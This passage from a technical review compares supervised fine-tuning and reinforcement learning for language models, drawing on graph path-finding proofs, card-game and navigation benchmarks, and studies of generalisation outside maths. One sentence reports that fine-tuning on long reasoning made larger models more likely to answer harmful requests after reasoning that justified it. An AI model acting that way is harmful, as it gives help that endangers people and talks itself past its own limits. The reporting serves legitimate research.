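Both atomic tasks require chaining, but on unseen relations the model answers more than two thirds of the questions correctly when the facts are in the prompt and fails almost completely when it has to recall them. If SFT had taught the models only to reproduce particular paths, the prompt-only model should have failed too.

The more likely obstacle is that the weights-only model had never practised retrieving that kind of fact in answer to a question. It may have learned a sentence about someone's rival from a biography without learning to produce the rival's name when asked. *Physics of Language Models* (2023) had earlier reported a similar gap in a model that memorised everyone's biography in pretraining and was then fine-tuned on questions about half of the people. The model answered those questions almost perfectly but mostly failed on the other half,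 although it gave their birth dates correctly 33% of the time. Fine-tuning had covered the same relations but not those people, so the result shows only that a model can store a fact without being able to retrieve it.

A theoretical result comes closer to the case of a new relation. Xu and Chen (2025), in *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers*, studied a simplified model that learns facts from statements and is then fine-tuned to answer questions. They proved that fine-tuning need not revisit every fact, but it must cover enough of the phrasings in which the model learned them. "Was born in" and "hails from", for example, are two phrasings of one relation. If there are *R* phrasings in all and each fact appears in *K* of them, chosen at random, then the chance that *N* fine-tuning facts all miss a given phrasing is

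$$\left(1-\frac{K}{R}\right)^N \approx e^{-NK/R}.$$

Xu and Chen show that stored facts can remain inaccessible when the number of fine-tuning facts times the number of phrasings per fact (*NK*) is not large compared with the total number of phrasings (*R*). With 100 phrasings and five per fact, a given phrasing has a 36% chance of not appearing among 20 fine-tuning facts, and a less than 1% chance of not appearing among 100. They found the predicted trends in experiments with GPT-2 and a Llama model of about 1 billion parameters. A relation that no fine-tuning question uses is an extreme case of poor coverage, but only by analogy, because their proof concerns different phrasings of one relation and a single-layer network.

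Poor recall probably does not explain the whole collapse on mixed questions. The unseen relation in a mixed question might be in the prompt or in the weights. If it were in the weights half the time, and moving between the two sources caused no extra errors, accuracy would be about 37%, based on the appendix scores. All three published accuracy figures for SFT on mixed questions are lower than that. Either the unseen relation was in the weights much more than half the time, or moving between sources caused extra errors.

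The RL results favour the second explanation. The RL-trained model reached 50.9%, so if it could still recall only 3.7% of facts about unseen relations, at most about half of the questions depended on recalling such a fact. However, RL may also have improved recall, in which case this limit would not apply.

Mistakes in the written reasoning also suggest two separate problems. For questions that a model got wrong both before and after RL, Cheng and colleagues found the first step where its reasoning departed from the correct solution. They recorded whether that step needed a supplied fact or a remembered one, and how far along the path it came.

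| Training | First mistake on a supplied fact | First mistake on a remembered fact | Average position on the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on mixed questions | 90% | 10% | 54.5% |
| The same, then RL on mixed questions | 86% | 14% | 45.0% |
| SFT on atomic skills | 86% | 14% | 18.5% |
| The same, then RL on mixed questions | 30% | 70% | 71.8% |

Before RL, both models usually went wrong on a fact in the prompt, and the atomic model did so very early. The model trained on mixed questions often chose the wrong relation when moving from a remembered fact to one in the prompt. These errors are evidence against an explanation based on recall alone, although an early reading mistake can hide a later recall failure. After the full recipe, most first mistakes were recall failures, usually at the last hop. RL seems to have largely fixed the step from remembered facts to those in the prompt, leaving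 recall as the main difficulty.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that the last hop is hard because the bridges between facts are people. Relations such as boss and sibling occur throughout the training paths, but the model gets less practice with the relation that leads to the final answer. This explanation is also based on recall.

Researchers could measure how much recall contributes by adding one-hop questions about the held-out relations, such as "Who is Justin Martinez's rival?", to SFT while still keeping those relations out of its multi-hop questions. Accuracy on mixed questions with those relations should rise sharply if the model mainly lacks practice at retrieving such facts, but change little if it has memorised whole paths.

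## Finding paths in a graph: what imitation memorises and what exploration adds

Cheng and colleagues found that RL helped a model more than SFT did on relations absent from fine-tuning, but they could not establish why from their measurements. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied the simpler task of finding a route through a graph, where they could prove what a model learns from each kind of training.

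A graph here is a set of nodes joined by one-way edges. The prompt names a source and a target, and the model writes a path from one to the other, node by node. Each edge is like a fact stored in the weights, and the nodes along the path are like bridge entities. Unlike a question such as "Who employs Ann's spouse?", the prompt does not specify which relations to follow, so at every node the model must choose an edge that leads towards the target. More than one path may be correct.

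The main experiments used a random graph of 100 nodes, in which each possible edge had a 15% chance of existing. The model was a one-layer transformer with a single attention head and no pretraining. SFT first trained it on ten random paths for each of about 20% of the node pairs whose source can reach their target. RL then used the same pairs without supplying any paths. The test used the other 80%, which combined familiar nodes into new source-target pairs.

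### What the fitted model memorises

The proofs assume that the model's scores for the next node depend only on the target and the current node. This is reasonable because nothing else matters for finding a route. The trained models also roughly behaved this way, with most of the attention going to the target and current nodes in both one-layer and two-layer models.

Let *N*(*t*, *c*, *k*) be the number of times that training paths with target *t* go from node *c* to node *k*. The SFT loss then splits into a separate part for each combination of target and current node, and the best possible fit copies the observed frequencies:

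$$P(k \mid t, c) = \frac{N(t,c,k)}{\sum_{k'} N(t,c,k')}.$$

This holds wherever the denominator is above zero. If no training path to *t* left *c*, the loss does not depend on the model's output there, so that output can be any distribution.

The consequence can be seen in a graph with five edges: S → A, A → T, S → B, B → T and T → U. Suppose the training data contain three paths: S-A-T with target T, S-B with target B, and B-T-U with target U. The counts below leave out the marker that ends each path.

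| Target | Current node | Next node in training | Fitted model's next node |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | S | A, once | A |
| T | A | T, once | T |
| B | S | B, once | B |
| U | B | T, once | T |
| U | T | U, once | U |
| T | B | never seen | anything |

The path from B to T is a single edge. That edge appeared in training as part of B-T-U, but only with U as the target. The count for target T at node B is therefore zero, and the fitted model may or may not answer correctly when asked for a path from B to T.

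The theorem therefore allows for failure but does not predict it. What a real network does with an unseen combination depends on what it carries over from other combinations. *ALPINE* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by much of the same team, gives a more definite prediction. It analyses a simplified transformer that scores each candidate for the next node by adding two numbers. The first is high if training contained an edge from the current node to the candidate. The second is high if the candidate appeared, after the starting node, on some training path to the target. At B with target T, both numbers are high for node T, so this model would get the question right.

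It would have trouble with S to U. The neighbours of S are A and B, and neither appeared after the start of a training path to U. T and U did, but S has no edge to either. No candidate for the next node therefore scores well on both adjacency and past appearance, although a person could simply join S-A-T to T-U. *ALPINE* calls this a failure to learn transitivity, and also found it in ordinary transformers with up to six layers. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction*, report that such models are over 90% accurate on pairs like B to T and about 60% accurate on pairs one step harder, like S to U. Imitation is evidently less rigid than the co-occurrence theorem allows, but it is weaker when a path must join pieces of several training paths.

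### How a detour adds the missing count

Suppose the model is now trained with RL to find a path from S to T, a pair it can already answer, and one rollout happens to be S-B-T. The path is valid, so it earns a reward, and training on it adds one count for going from S to B with target T and one for going from B to T with target T. The second count is the one that was missing, so the model can now answer B to T, even though that pair was never a prompt in SFT or RL.

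The model can learn the detour only if it samples it. A perfectly fitted model never would, because the formula gives A a probability of 1 at S when the target is T. Real training stops short of a perfect fit and leaves the other nodes some probability. If the model goes to B 1% of the time and from there picks T one time in five, it will produce S-B-T in 0.2% of rollouts. A thousand rollouts would then have about an 86% chance of including it at least once. But rollouts through A nearly always succeed and rollouts through B usually fail, so the average update at S favours A. The model has to sample the detour before these updates make it too rare.

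The RL method in these proofs is policy gradient, the basic method underlying GRPO. It weights the log-probability of each rollout *o* by its reward *R*. When the reward is 1 for a valid path and 0 for any other, the wrong rollouts drop out of the loss:

$$-\sum_{o\ \text{sampled}} R(o)\,\log \pi_\theta(o \mid q) \;=\; -\sum_{o\ \text{correct}} \log \pi_\theta(o \mid q).$$

The right-hand side is the SFT loss on the model's own correct rollouts. Policy gradient with this reward is therefore rejection fine-tuning with fresh samples at every step. Any gain over SFT must come from which correct paths the model samples and how often, not from the loss. GRPO also penalises wrong answers, which the proof does not cover.

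In the experiment, further SFT on the original paths steadily lowered test accuracy, while policy gradient raised it from the same starting point. This fits the theory, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of exploration. The training data included only ten paths per pair, and many pairs had other valid paths. The comparison did not include SFT on new random paths for the same pairs, which would also have added missing counts. RL clearly offers a way to get those paths without anyone writing them, provided that something can check them.

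### Why the model settles on one route

Policy gradient without further restrictions reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs. Wang, Shen and colleagues continued training and counted how many different correct paths the model produced in 100 attempts at the same pair. The number kept falling until the model gave only one path per pair.

Every valid path earns the same reward, so the cause is chance. Suppose that at S, with target T, the model chooses A and B with equal probability. It samples one rollout, which goes through A and earns a reward. With a step size of 1, the update raises A's probability to 73% and lowers B's to 27%. If the rollout had gone through B, the figures would have been reversed. Averaged over the two outcomes, neither node's probability changes, but each outcome moves the model away from an even split, and its next rollout will probably go through the same node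 again.

The general result compares the model's choices with a uniform distribution *U* over the valid next nodes, using the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. Once the model has ruled out invalid nodes,

$$\mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, \pi_n) \le \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, \pi_{n+1})\right],$$

where π*ₙ* is the model's distribution after *n* updates. The expected distance from an even choice can never shrink. Studies of large models have also measured a loss of diversity during RL, but this proof may not explain it. GRPO learns nothing from a group of all-correct rollouts, so the drift should stop once the model always succeeds. Any narrowing would have to happen earlier, while some rollouts still fail.

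Test accuracy also fell once diversity had become low. The additive model in *ALPINE* suggests why. It uses the same score for "B lies on the way to T" at every current node. Each time the model chooses A over B at S, training lowers that score, which hurts accuracy on any test question whose only route to T runs through B. The table of counts does not explain the drop, because a model that stored each combination separately would keep what it had learned about B even after it stopped choosing B.

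A common remedy is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If π₀ is the starting model, λ the strength of the penalty, and *p*ₖ the chance that a rollout going to node *k* turns out valid, then training settles where each node has either no probability or

$$\pi(k \mid t,c) \propto \pi_0(k \mid t,c)\, e^{p_k/\lambda}.$$

If A and B are both sure to lead to a valid path, the exponential is the same for both, so they keep their original proportions, which preserves diversity. The drawback appears when the starting model is wrong. The next table applies the formula to a choice between a node that always leads to a valid path and one that never does.

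| Strength of penalty (λ) | Right node starts at 50% | Right node starts at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 7% |
| 0.2 | 99% | 60% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 99.6% |

A strong penalty severely hinders training unless the starting model is already fairly good. In the main experiment, models trained with a penalty kept a variety of correct paths but did not reach full training accuracy. The penalty limited the late fall in test accuracy, but it also limited the possible gain.

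In a second experiment, RL included some pairs that SFT had not covered and left out some that it had. Without a penalty, or with λ at 0.0001, the model learned the new pairs much better than with stronger penalties. But without a penalty it also kept forgetting the pairs that RL left out. Setting λ to 0.0001 gave the best balance and improved accuracy on pairs that neither stage had used.

### Why Q-learning needs a score for each step

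Q-learning is an older RL method, well known from game-playing programs and rarely used for language models. It treats the model's score for a step as an estimate of the total reward still to come. Writing *f*(*t*, *c*)[*k*] for the score of moving from *c* to *k* with target *t*, and *r* for the reward at that step, it minimises

$$\left(f(t,c)[k] - r - \max_{k'} f(t,k)[k']\right)^2.$$

The value of a step is its immediate reward plus the value of the best step available afterwards.

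This fails when the reward comes only at the end of a valid path. For any step that does not reach the target, *r* is zero, so the score of moving to *k* becomes the best score available at *k*, regardless of the current node. In the small graph, a jump from U to A, which have no edge between them, would score the same as the valid move from S to A. Wang, Shen and colleagues prove that, for each target, all such scores end up equal wherever training converges. In the experiment, accuracy fell to nearly zero on both training and test pairs.

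A reward for each step fixes the problem. The model gains 1 for reaching the target and loses 1 whenever it moves between nodes that have no edge. Let *E*(*c*, *k*) be 1 if there is an edge from *c* to *k*, and *R*(*t*, *k*) be 1 if *k* is the target or can reach it, with both 0 otherwise. The scores then approach

$$f(t,c)[k] \to E(c,k) + R(t,k) - 1.$$

At S with target T, nodes A and B both score 1, S and T score 0, and U scores −1. Unlike policy gradient, the method does not tend to abandon one of the two correct nodes. The scores also reflect the true connections of the whole graph, including those that training paths never showed, so S to U is no longer especially difficult. But the gaps between scores are small. Ordinary sampling from these five nodes would pick A or B only 70% of the time, so the model has to take the highest score or sample at a low temperature, which exaggerates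 the differences.

The proof also requires that training keep trying every combination of target, current node and next node, and a graph of 100 nodes has a million combinations. This requirement is easier to meet because the method can learn from rollouts produced by another model. In the experiment, rollouts from the fixed starting model worked about as well as rollouts from the model being trained.

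Q-learning with step rewards matched policy gradient on training accuracy and did significantly better on test pairs. But it received feedback on every invalid step, while policy gradient received feedback only on whether the whole path was valid. The result is good evidence for combining Q-learning with step rewards, but it does not show that Q-learning makes better use of the same information. Q-learning was also slower when RL training included pairs the starting model handled badly.

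Wang, Shen and colleagues also tested the methods on Blocksworld, a planning benchmark that involves rearranging stacks of blocks one block at a time. The graph's nodes were the 73 possible arrangements of four blocks, and its edges were the legal moves. The 50,000 paths in the SFT data covered every edge, but the trained model still gave low weight to some edges, especially rare ones. Policy gradient improved the weights, and Q-learning recovered nearly all the edges.

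This confirms that SFT can underweight a step that appears in the training data. It provides no evidence about new questions, because the training data included every pair of arrangements, and little about language, because the model received one token for each arrangement and no description of the blocks.

### Where the theory stops applying

In the co-occurrence theorem, each combination of target and current node is a separate entry in a table. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, found a case where transformers do much better than such a table would. Their graph was a star, with many arms of equal length extending from a centre. The training data contained each edge on its own, in both directions, and the correct first step from the centre for 75% of the arms. For the remaining arms, the model was given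 the far end and had to name the first node on the way there.

The model's accuracy reached as much as 100% on graphs of up to 50,000 nodes, with no RL and no written steps, although any answer would have been consistent with the theorem. Training had placed the embeddings of nodes on the same arm close together, so the model could pick whichever first node lay nearest the target. This arrangement formed even when the model trained on edges alone. The model failed when the embeddings were frozen. A star graph suits this method because each end belongs to just one arm, though Noroozizadeh and colleagues also report success on some harder graphs.

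Other changes to supervised training also help. Zhong and colleagues trained models to predict several future nodes at each step instead of one. Errors in predicting the second node then also help correct the choice of the first, and the model learns some connections that no training path showed, though it also learns a few edges that do not exist. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) studied star graphs whose edges appear in the prompt. Standard training leaves the model guessing which arm to take, because it sees the correct earlier nodes during training and can predict every node after the first by looking up one edge. Hiding some of those nodes made the task learnable, although less reliably as the stars grew. These results weaken the claim that models trained by imitation must memorise, but not the narrower claim that they often do after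 plain SFT on a fixed set of paths.

Storing one fixed graph in the weights is another restriction, because a model could instead learn a procedure that works on any graph. Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) proved in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* that RL can teach such a procedure. Their prompt lists the edges of two separate chains, in any order, and a starting node. The model writes nodes until it reaches the end of either chain, and earns a reward if that chain contains the starting node. Their one-layer model begins by treating all nodes alike, so whatever it learns at one node applies to the rest, unlike in a table with separate entries. With a slight initial preference for forward steps, it learns to follow the edges one by one, and this rule also works from harder starting points than those in training.

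But it needs easy examples, in which the starting node is close to the end. On a long chain, an untrained model will almost certainly jump elsewhere before it reaches the end, and after a jump it is equally likely to finish on either chain. It therefore earns the reward about half the time by chance, and the reward carries almost no information about which steps were good. Ran-Milo and colleagues proved that, without easy examples, the model barely changes for a training time that grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

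They found a similar effect when they used RL to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a pretrained model that writes out its reasoning, to solve systems of arithmetic equations. All the models in the table were tested on problems at difficulty level 15.

| Difficulty levels in RL training | Accuracy at level 15 |
|---|---|
| 15 only | 52.9% |
| 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

The last row is the most striking because that model never trained on anything as hard as the test. But training only on very easy problems failed. The experiment takes the idea that RL must be able to find useful rollouts and extends it to a pretrained model that writes out its reasoning. It also suggests that such a model gains more than a set of missing counts.

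Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026) report results less favourable to RL in *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, which tested models on shortest paths. They found that the models did well on maps they had not seen but consistently failed on longer routes. They also found that the coverage of the training data limited what the models could do, and that RL made training more stable without extending those limits. The conflict with Wang, Shen and colleagues may be smaller than it looks, because in their theory RL can add only the routes that the starting model sometimes samples, and the supervised data largely determine which routes those are.

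Applying the theory to pretrained language models takes several further steps, because they differ from the model Wang, Shen and colleagues studied. That model writes only the path itself, so it cannot try a route and backtrack from a dead end, as a model with a free chain of thought can. A pretrained model has also learned a good deal about how its "nodes" resemble each other. If it has learned how relations such as employer and spouse work for thousands of people, it need not start from nothing with each new person.

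Many multi-hop questions also lack the detours that the theory relies on. In Cheng and colleagues' biographies, each question states its relation path, so usually only one route leads to the answer. A correct rollout would then repeat the worked solution's chain of facts, so policy gradient with a 0-1 reward should add little to SFT on the same questions. Yet when they compared the two methods on equal data, RL did better than SFT on unseen relations, perhaps because GRPO also learns from wrong answers.

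## A card game and a navigation task: whether fine-tuning only memorises

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) did much to popularise the view that RL generalises better than SFT, and its title became a slogan. Later experiments have shown that the result depends heavily on the SFT data and on when SFT stops.

### Familiar tasks under new rules

Chu and colleagues used two tasks. In GeneralPoints, a card game, the model must combine four cards to make 24, using each card once. During training the jack, queen and king all count as 10. In the test they count as 11, 12 and 13, and every hand contains at least one of them. For an ace, a 3, a 6 and a king, a correct answer is 10 × 3 − 6 ÷ 1 under the training rule and 6 × (13 − 1) ÷ 3 under the test rule.

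In the second task, V-IRL, the model follows written directions through real city streets. It trains with compass directions such as "north" but must use relative ones such as "slightly left" in the test. Each task has a text version and an image version, and the prompt always states the current rule.

Both tasks take several steps, but neither requires a new chain of facts. The out-of-distribution versions change the meaning of a familiar symbol or the vocabulary for a familiar action. Success or failure on them therefore doesn't establish whether a model can combine facts in new ways.

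The experiments used Llama-3.2-Vision-11B. RL failed when applied directly to this model, which wrote long, rambling answers that earned no useful reward, so Chu and colleagues first gave it some SFT. From that checkpoint, they continued with either more SFT or RL, using equal amounts of computation. The RL method was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a forerunner of GRPO that estimates advantages with a second network. The table gives accuracy under the new rules, measured by solved hands in the card game and correct individual steps in navigation.

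| Task | Shared start | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

Chu and colleagues published learning curves for performance on the training rules, but no final figures. SFT apparently kept up with RL except in the card game with images, where no SFT setting exceeded 30%.

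RL also did better than SFT when only the images changed. Training on black suits with RL raised accuracy on red suits from 23.6% to 41.2%, while SFT lowered it to 13.7%. Training in New York with RL raised the number of successful routes in cities around the world from 3 of 18 (16.7%) to 14 (77.8%), while SFT lowered it to 2 (11.1%).

The results consistently point in the same direction, but their size should be interpreted cautiously. RL still failed on 85% of the text hands. In navigation, the drop to 1.3% probably overstates how much ability SFT destroyed. The instructions contain both vocabularies ("turn right to face north"), so the model only has to pick the other word. The published examples begin with a turn, and a run ends after two failed attempts, so a model that keeps outputting "north" fails before it reaches any step it could still do.

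The RL gain in the card game also depended on feedback. The model could try again after a message explaining its mistake, and the improvement grew from 0.5 points with one attempt to 6.0 points with ten. The SFT data had only single, perfect answers. Chu and colleagues also tried SFT on transcripts with mistakes and feedback, and accuracy under the new rule still fell. They concluded that SFT itself causes memorisation, whatever the data, but one alternative dataset is weak evidence for that claim.

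In the card game, giving SFT and RL equal computation also meant that SFT trained on about three times as many tokens. Chu and colleagues estimate that RL generates about six tokens for every token it trains on, and that generating a token takes a third as much computation as training on one. Including generation, each RL training token therefore takes about three times as much computation as an SFT token. This difference matters if SFT harms out-of-distribution performance late in training.

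### An early peak

In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) repeated the text tasks with Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen2.5-7B and tested the models throughout training. They added a third task, in which models trained to find the rank of a matrix had to compute a determinant.

In the card game, Llama's accuracy under the new rule peaked at checkpoint 140 of 1,100, and Qwen's at checkpoint 120 of 800. Both then declined, while accuracy under the training rule kept rising. Loss on unseen hands under the training rule also kept falling, so the usual check for overfitting would not have detected the decline. RL after the end of SFT raised accuracy under the new rule, as Chu and colleagues had found. But in all three tasks, an earlier SFT checkpoint did better than the final RL model.

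RL helped Llama only when it started from a checkpoint between about 420 and 1,200, when the model solved roughly 40% to 80% of hands under the training rule. Like GRPO, PPO learns little when nearly all attempts fail or nearly all succeed.

Jin and colleagues think RL helps because a hand can have several solutions. If the training answer is 10 × 3 − 6 ÷ 1, SFT lowers the probability of 10 × 3 − 6 × 1, which is also correct, whereas RL rewards both. To look for the damage in the weights, they split each weight matrix into a set of directions and a strength for each direction. Restoring the earlier strengths made almost no difference. Restoring some of the earlier directions brought back much of Llama's lost accuracy under the new rule. However, SFT and RL rotated the directions in very similar patterns, so this analysis doesn't explain why SFT reduces accuracy and RL restores it.

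The claim that RL never beats the SFT peak is less certain than the decline. Llama's peak was 17.5%, or 41 of 234 hands, and the next checkpoint scored 15.0%. The highest of many noisy scores tends to overstate the true level. A developer who doesn't know how the rule will change also can't find the peak, because that requires test questions under the new rule. RL is therefore a useful repair after too much SFT, even if it only restores an ability the model had before.

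### A rule that never varied

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, asked what a fine-tuned model does when it fails under a new rule. They used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, and renamed Sokoban's moves "up", "down", "left" and "right" at test time. In one test, the prompt stated the new rule but the scorer still applied the old one. This distinguished models that ignored the prompt, which would pass, from models that had lost the skill, which would fail.

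Qwen2.5-7B, trained on answers without reasoning, solved 98% of ordinary Sokoban puzzles, none with renamed moves, and 93% in the misleading test. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern in the card game, with 71%, 0% and 68%. These models could still play, but they had stopped reading the rule. That is a reasonable thing to learn from data in which the rule is always the same, because reading it never helps to predict the answer. (Qwen in the card game was an exception. It got about a quarter of the hands right when face cards counted as 5 or 7, and almost none in the misleading test.)

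Lin and colleagues then varied the rule during training, using random words for the Sokoban moves and several values for the face cards. Separately, they replaced the bare answers with written reasoning. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B in the card game.

| Training | Training rule | Face cards count as 5 | Face cards count as 11, 12, 13 | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 71% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
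| SFT on answers, varied rules | 82% | 64% | 6% | 0% |
| SFT on written reasoning | 96% | 91% | 86% | 18% |
| SFT on written reasoning, varied rules | 97% | 93% | 89% | 23% |
| Short SFT, then RL | 92% | 87% | 76% | 37% |

The fourth column is Chu and colleagues' test, which evidently combines two difficulties, noticing the new rule and calculating with numbers above 10. Varied rules solved only the first, so accuracy was 64% with fives but 6% with the larger numbers. Written reasoning largely solved both. The variation mattered more in Sokoban. With arbitrary symbols for the moves, Qwen scored 22% after SFT on reasoning alone and 100% when the rules also varied.

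These experiments refute the idea that SFT must memorise the rule, but they are a poor test of whether SFT beats RL. The written reasoning came from Qwen3-8B after RL on the same tasks, so the SFT models imitated an RL-trained model. The RL baseline was also weak in Sokoban. Llama solved only 43% of ordinary puzzles there, and it was rewarded for matching an expert's move, which leaves little room for exploration. Lin and colleagues also reported the checkpoint with the highest average test score for each method, which hides any later decline.

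### Giving SFT as many answers as RL

Comparisons of RL and SFT usually differ in how many answers each method trains on: RL samples several per question, while SFT trains on one. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed this difference in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,000 maths questions and tested it on twelve benchmarks outside maths, covering science, planning and other subjects. RL used eight rollouts per question. The SFT answers came from the larger Qwen3-14B, from the RL-trained model itself, or from both.

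| Training | Number of answers | Average outside maths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 33.8 |
| RL | about 138,000 | 43.8 |
| SFT, answers from Qwen3-14B | 15,607 | 34.9 |
| SFT, answers from the RL-trained model | 14,512 | 38.7 |
| SFT, 70% RL-trained model, 30% Qwen3-14B | about 15,000 | 40.1 |
| SFT, answers from Qwen3-14B | about 138,000 | 36.7 |
| SFT, answers from the RL-trained model | about 138,000 | 43.7 |
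| SFT, 90% RL-trained model, 10% Qwen3-14B | about 138,000 | 44.4 |

The larger SFT sets matched RL's mix of 39,623 correct answers and 98,641 wrong ones. Training on the correct answers alone brought SFT to slightly below RL, and adding the wrong ones closed the gap. This is odd, since SFT teaches the model to imitate the wrong answers while GRPO pushes it away from them. Hou and colleagues suggest that many wrong answers contain good intermediate steps. More computation doesn't explain the gain, because training repeatedly on fewer answers worked less well, although the model processed about the same number of examples in total.

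The best SFT result is 0.6 points above RL, which is about one standard error of the difference. Hou and colleagues did not repeat the training runs. With Qwen3-8B-Base, the best SFT mixture scored 42.6 and RL scored 42.5. SFT therefore matched RL, but there is no good evidence that it did better.

In the comparison with about 15,000 answers, two closely related multiple-choice tests, MMLU-Pro and MMLU-Pro+, account for about 70% of RL's average lead over SFT on Qwen3-14B's answers. That SFT model scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, far below what guessing would score on questions with up to ten options. The model probably didn't give its answers in the format the scorer expected, so part of the measured gap in "reasoning" may be a difference in how well the models follow an answer format.

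Hou and colleagues attribute the benefit of more data to rare solution methods. They had another model label the methods in each answer and found 138, most of them uncommon. Larger datasets covered more of the rare ones. When they removed answers that used rare methods from the training data, the fine-tuned model used those methods 40 times in its correct MMLU-Pro answers, down from 108. This shows that the model picks up rare methods from the data, although the counts do not measure how much overall accuracy depended on these methods.

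They also prove a version of this for a one-layer transformer and questions that each have *K* valid methods. After SFT, the model reliably answers new questions that need a method used in at least 1/log *K* of the training answers. If the method appears in at most 1/*K* of them, the chance of a correct answer is at most one half. As in the theorem about paths through a graph, SFT is reliable only on what the training data cover. RL handles every method in this proof, but only because the proof uses the exact expected reward, which counts even correct answers that real RL would almost never sample.

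A smaller dataset sometimes helped too. SFT on only the 10,000 or so questions that the model had solved during RL did better outside maths than SFT on the full set of questions. GRPO makes this selection automatically. For models that process images and text, *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) likewise proposes filtering the SFT data to narrow the gap between SFT and RL.

### Longer training on better solutions

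Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* that stopping SFT early, as Jin and colleagues' results suggest doing, can be a mistake. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 maths problems with long worked reasoning from Qwen3-32B. After one pass through the data, maths scores had improved greatly, but results outside maths were mixed, and some were worse than before training. Over eight passes, scores on several benchmarks outside maths first dipped, then recovered and ended above the starting model's. Clear overfitting appeared only with a high, constant learning rate and sixteen passes.

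The two findings can both be true. In the card game, the test rule contradicts the training rule, so each further training example reinforces behaviour that the test penalises. Maths solutions don't conflict with chemistry questions in this way. Long reasoning is also harder to imitate than a short formula, and Ren and colleagues' models produced very long, unproductive answers for a time before they improved.

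Ren and colleagues also varied the data. Each dataset in the table has about 20,000 examples, and the scores are for maths (MATH500), science (GPQA-Diamond) and programming (LiveCodeBench).

| SFT data for Qwen3-14B-Base | Maths | Science | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 44.1% | 37.5% |
| Maths, long reasoning | 95.1% | 63.3% | 55.1% |
| The same, with only the final written solution | 82.4% | 48.3% | 40.3% |
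| Maths, short solutions written by people | 74.8% | 38.4% | 20.4% |
| Countdown, long reasoning | 91.5% | 53.0% | 43.8% |

The last row bears directly on the slogan because Countdown is almost the same game as GeneralPoints. In both, the player combines given numbers to reach a target. SFT on bare answers to such a game produced models that failed when a king was worth 13, but SFT on long solutions that included trying an approach, checking it and backtracking improved scores in science and programming. The short human solutions made the model worse at everything in the table, so a study that used only that kind of data would have attributed the decline to SFT itself.

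Smaller models gained less from the same data, and Qwen3-1.7B improved little or got worse on every benchmark. It kept writing long answers without reasoning better. Training on long reasoning data also made the larger models more likely to answer harmful requests, often after reasoning that justified doing so.

Hou and colleagues found that new answers helped more than repeated ones, but a result from Ren and colleagues appears to conflict with this. With the number of updates fixed, Ren and colleagues got 59.9% in science from eight passes over 2,500 examples and 46.8% from one pass over 20,000. A difference between the datasets may explain this. Hou and colleagues' large sets have eight answers to each question, many from a model close to the one in training, so even a single pass repeats every question. Ren and colleagues' single pass showed the model each problem once, with a solution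 in an unfamiliar style.

### The loss and the source of the answers

In each of the five studies, SFT and RL differed in the loss and in at least one of three other things: the source of the answers, the number of answers, and when training stopped.

| Study | Source of SFT answers | Amount of training | Stopping point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues | Expert solutions | Equal computation | Fixed budget |
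| Jin and colleagues | Expert solutions | RL added after SFT | Every stage tested; peak chosen on test data |
| Lin and colleagues | Search and expert solutions, or an RL-trained model | Not matched | Best test average for each method |
| Hou and colleagues | Qwen3-14B, the RL-trained model, or both | Equal numbers of answers | One pass for SFT |
| Ren and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | Equal numbers of updates | Fixed budget |

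The last row refers to a side experiment in which Ren and colleagues compared SFT with GRPO on the same questions. SFT did better on all five reasoning benchmarks, but only SFT learned from a stronger model's solutions. They say this result does not establish a general advantage for SFT.

Hou and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of the loss. When they trained on the RL-trained model's answers, in the quantities RL used, the ordinary SFT loss produced the same average score as RL. The loss therefore did not prevent generalisation in that setting. But getting those answers required running RL first, and training on the same quantity of answers from Qwen3-14B reached only 36.7. The slogan therefore holds only as a claim about data. RL finds answers that suit the model being trained, and a fixed SFT dataset of answers from another source often lacks them.

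Research on forgetting gives similar results. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that RL preserves a model's earlier abilities better than SFT at similar accuracy on the new task. Models lost more of these abilities when their KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, was larger. RL tends towards solutions close to the original model because it learns from what the model already writes. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), their experiments also showed that training on the model's own fresh samples explained the whole difference, while penalising wrong answers had no detectable effect. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also traces RL's advantage to the model's own samples, and reports that drawing new ones at the start of each pass through the data may be enough.

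However, a model that keeps its old abilities may still fail at new kinds of question, and *DeepSeekMath* found that RL still beat rejection fine-tuning with fresh samples on maths accuracy. None of these five studies ran that comparison on the card game or the navigation task. If SFT on the model's own correct answers, refreshed during training, performed as well as RL under the new rules, the loss function would explain little of the original result.

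## Composing functions and operations: whether a model must be shown compositions

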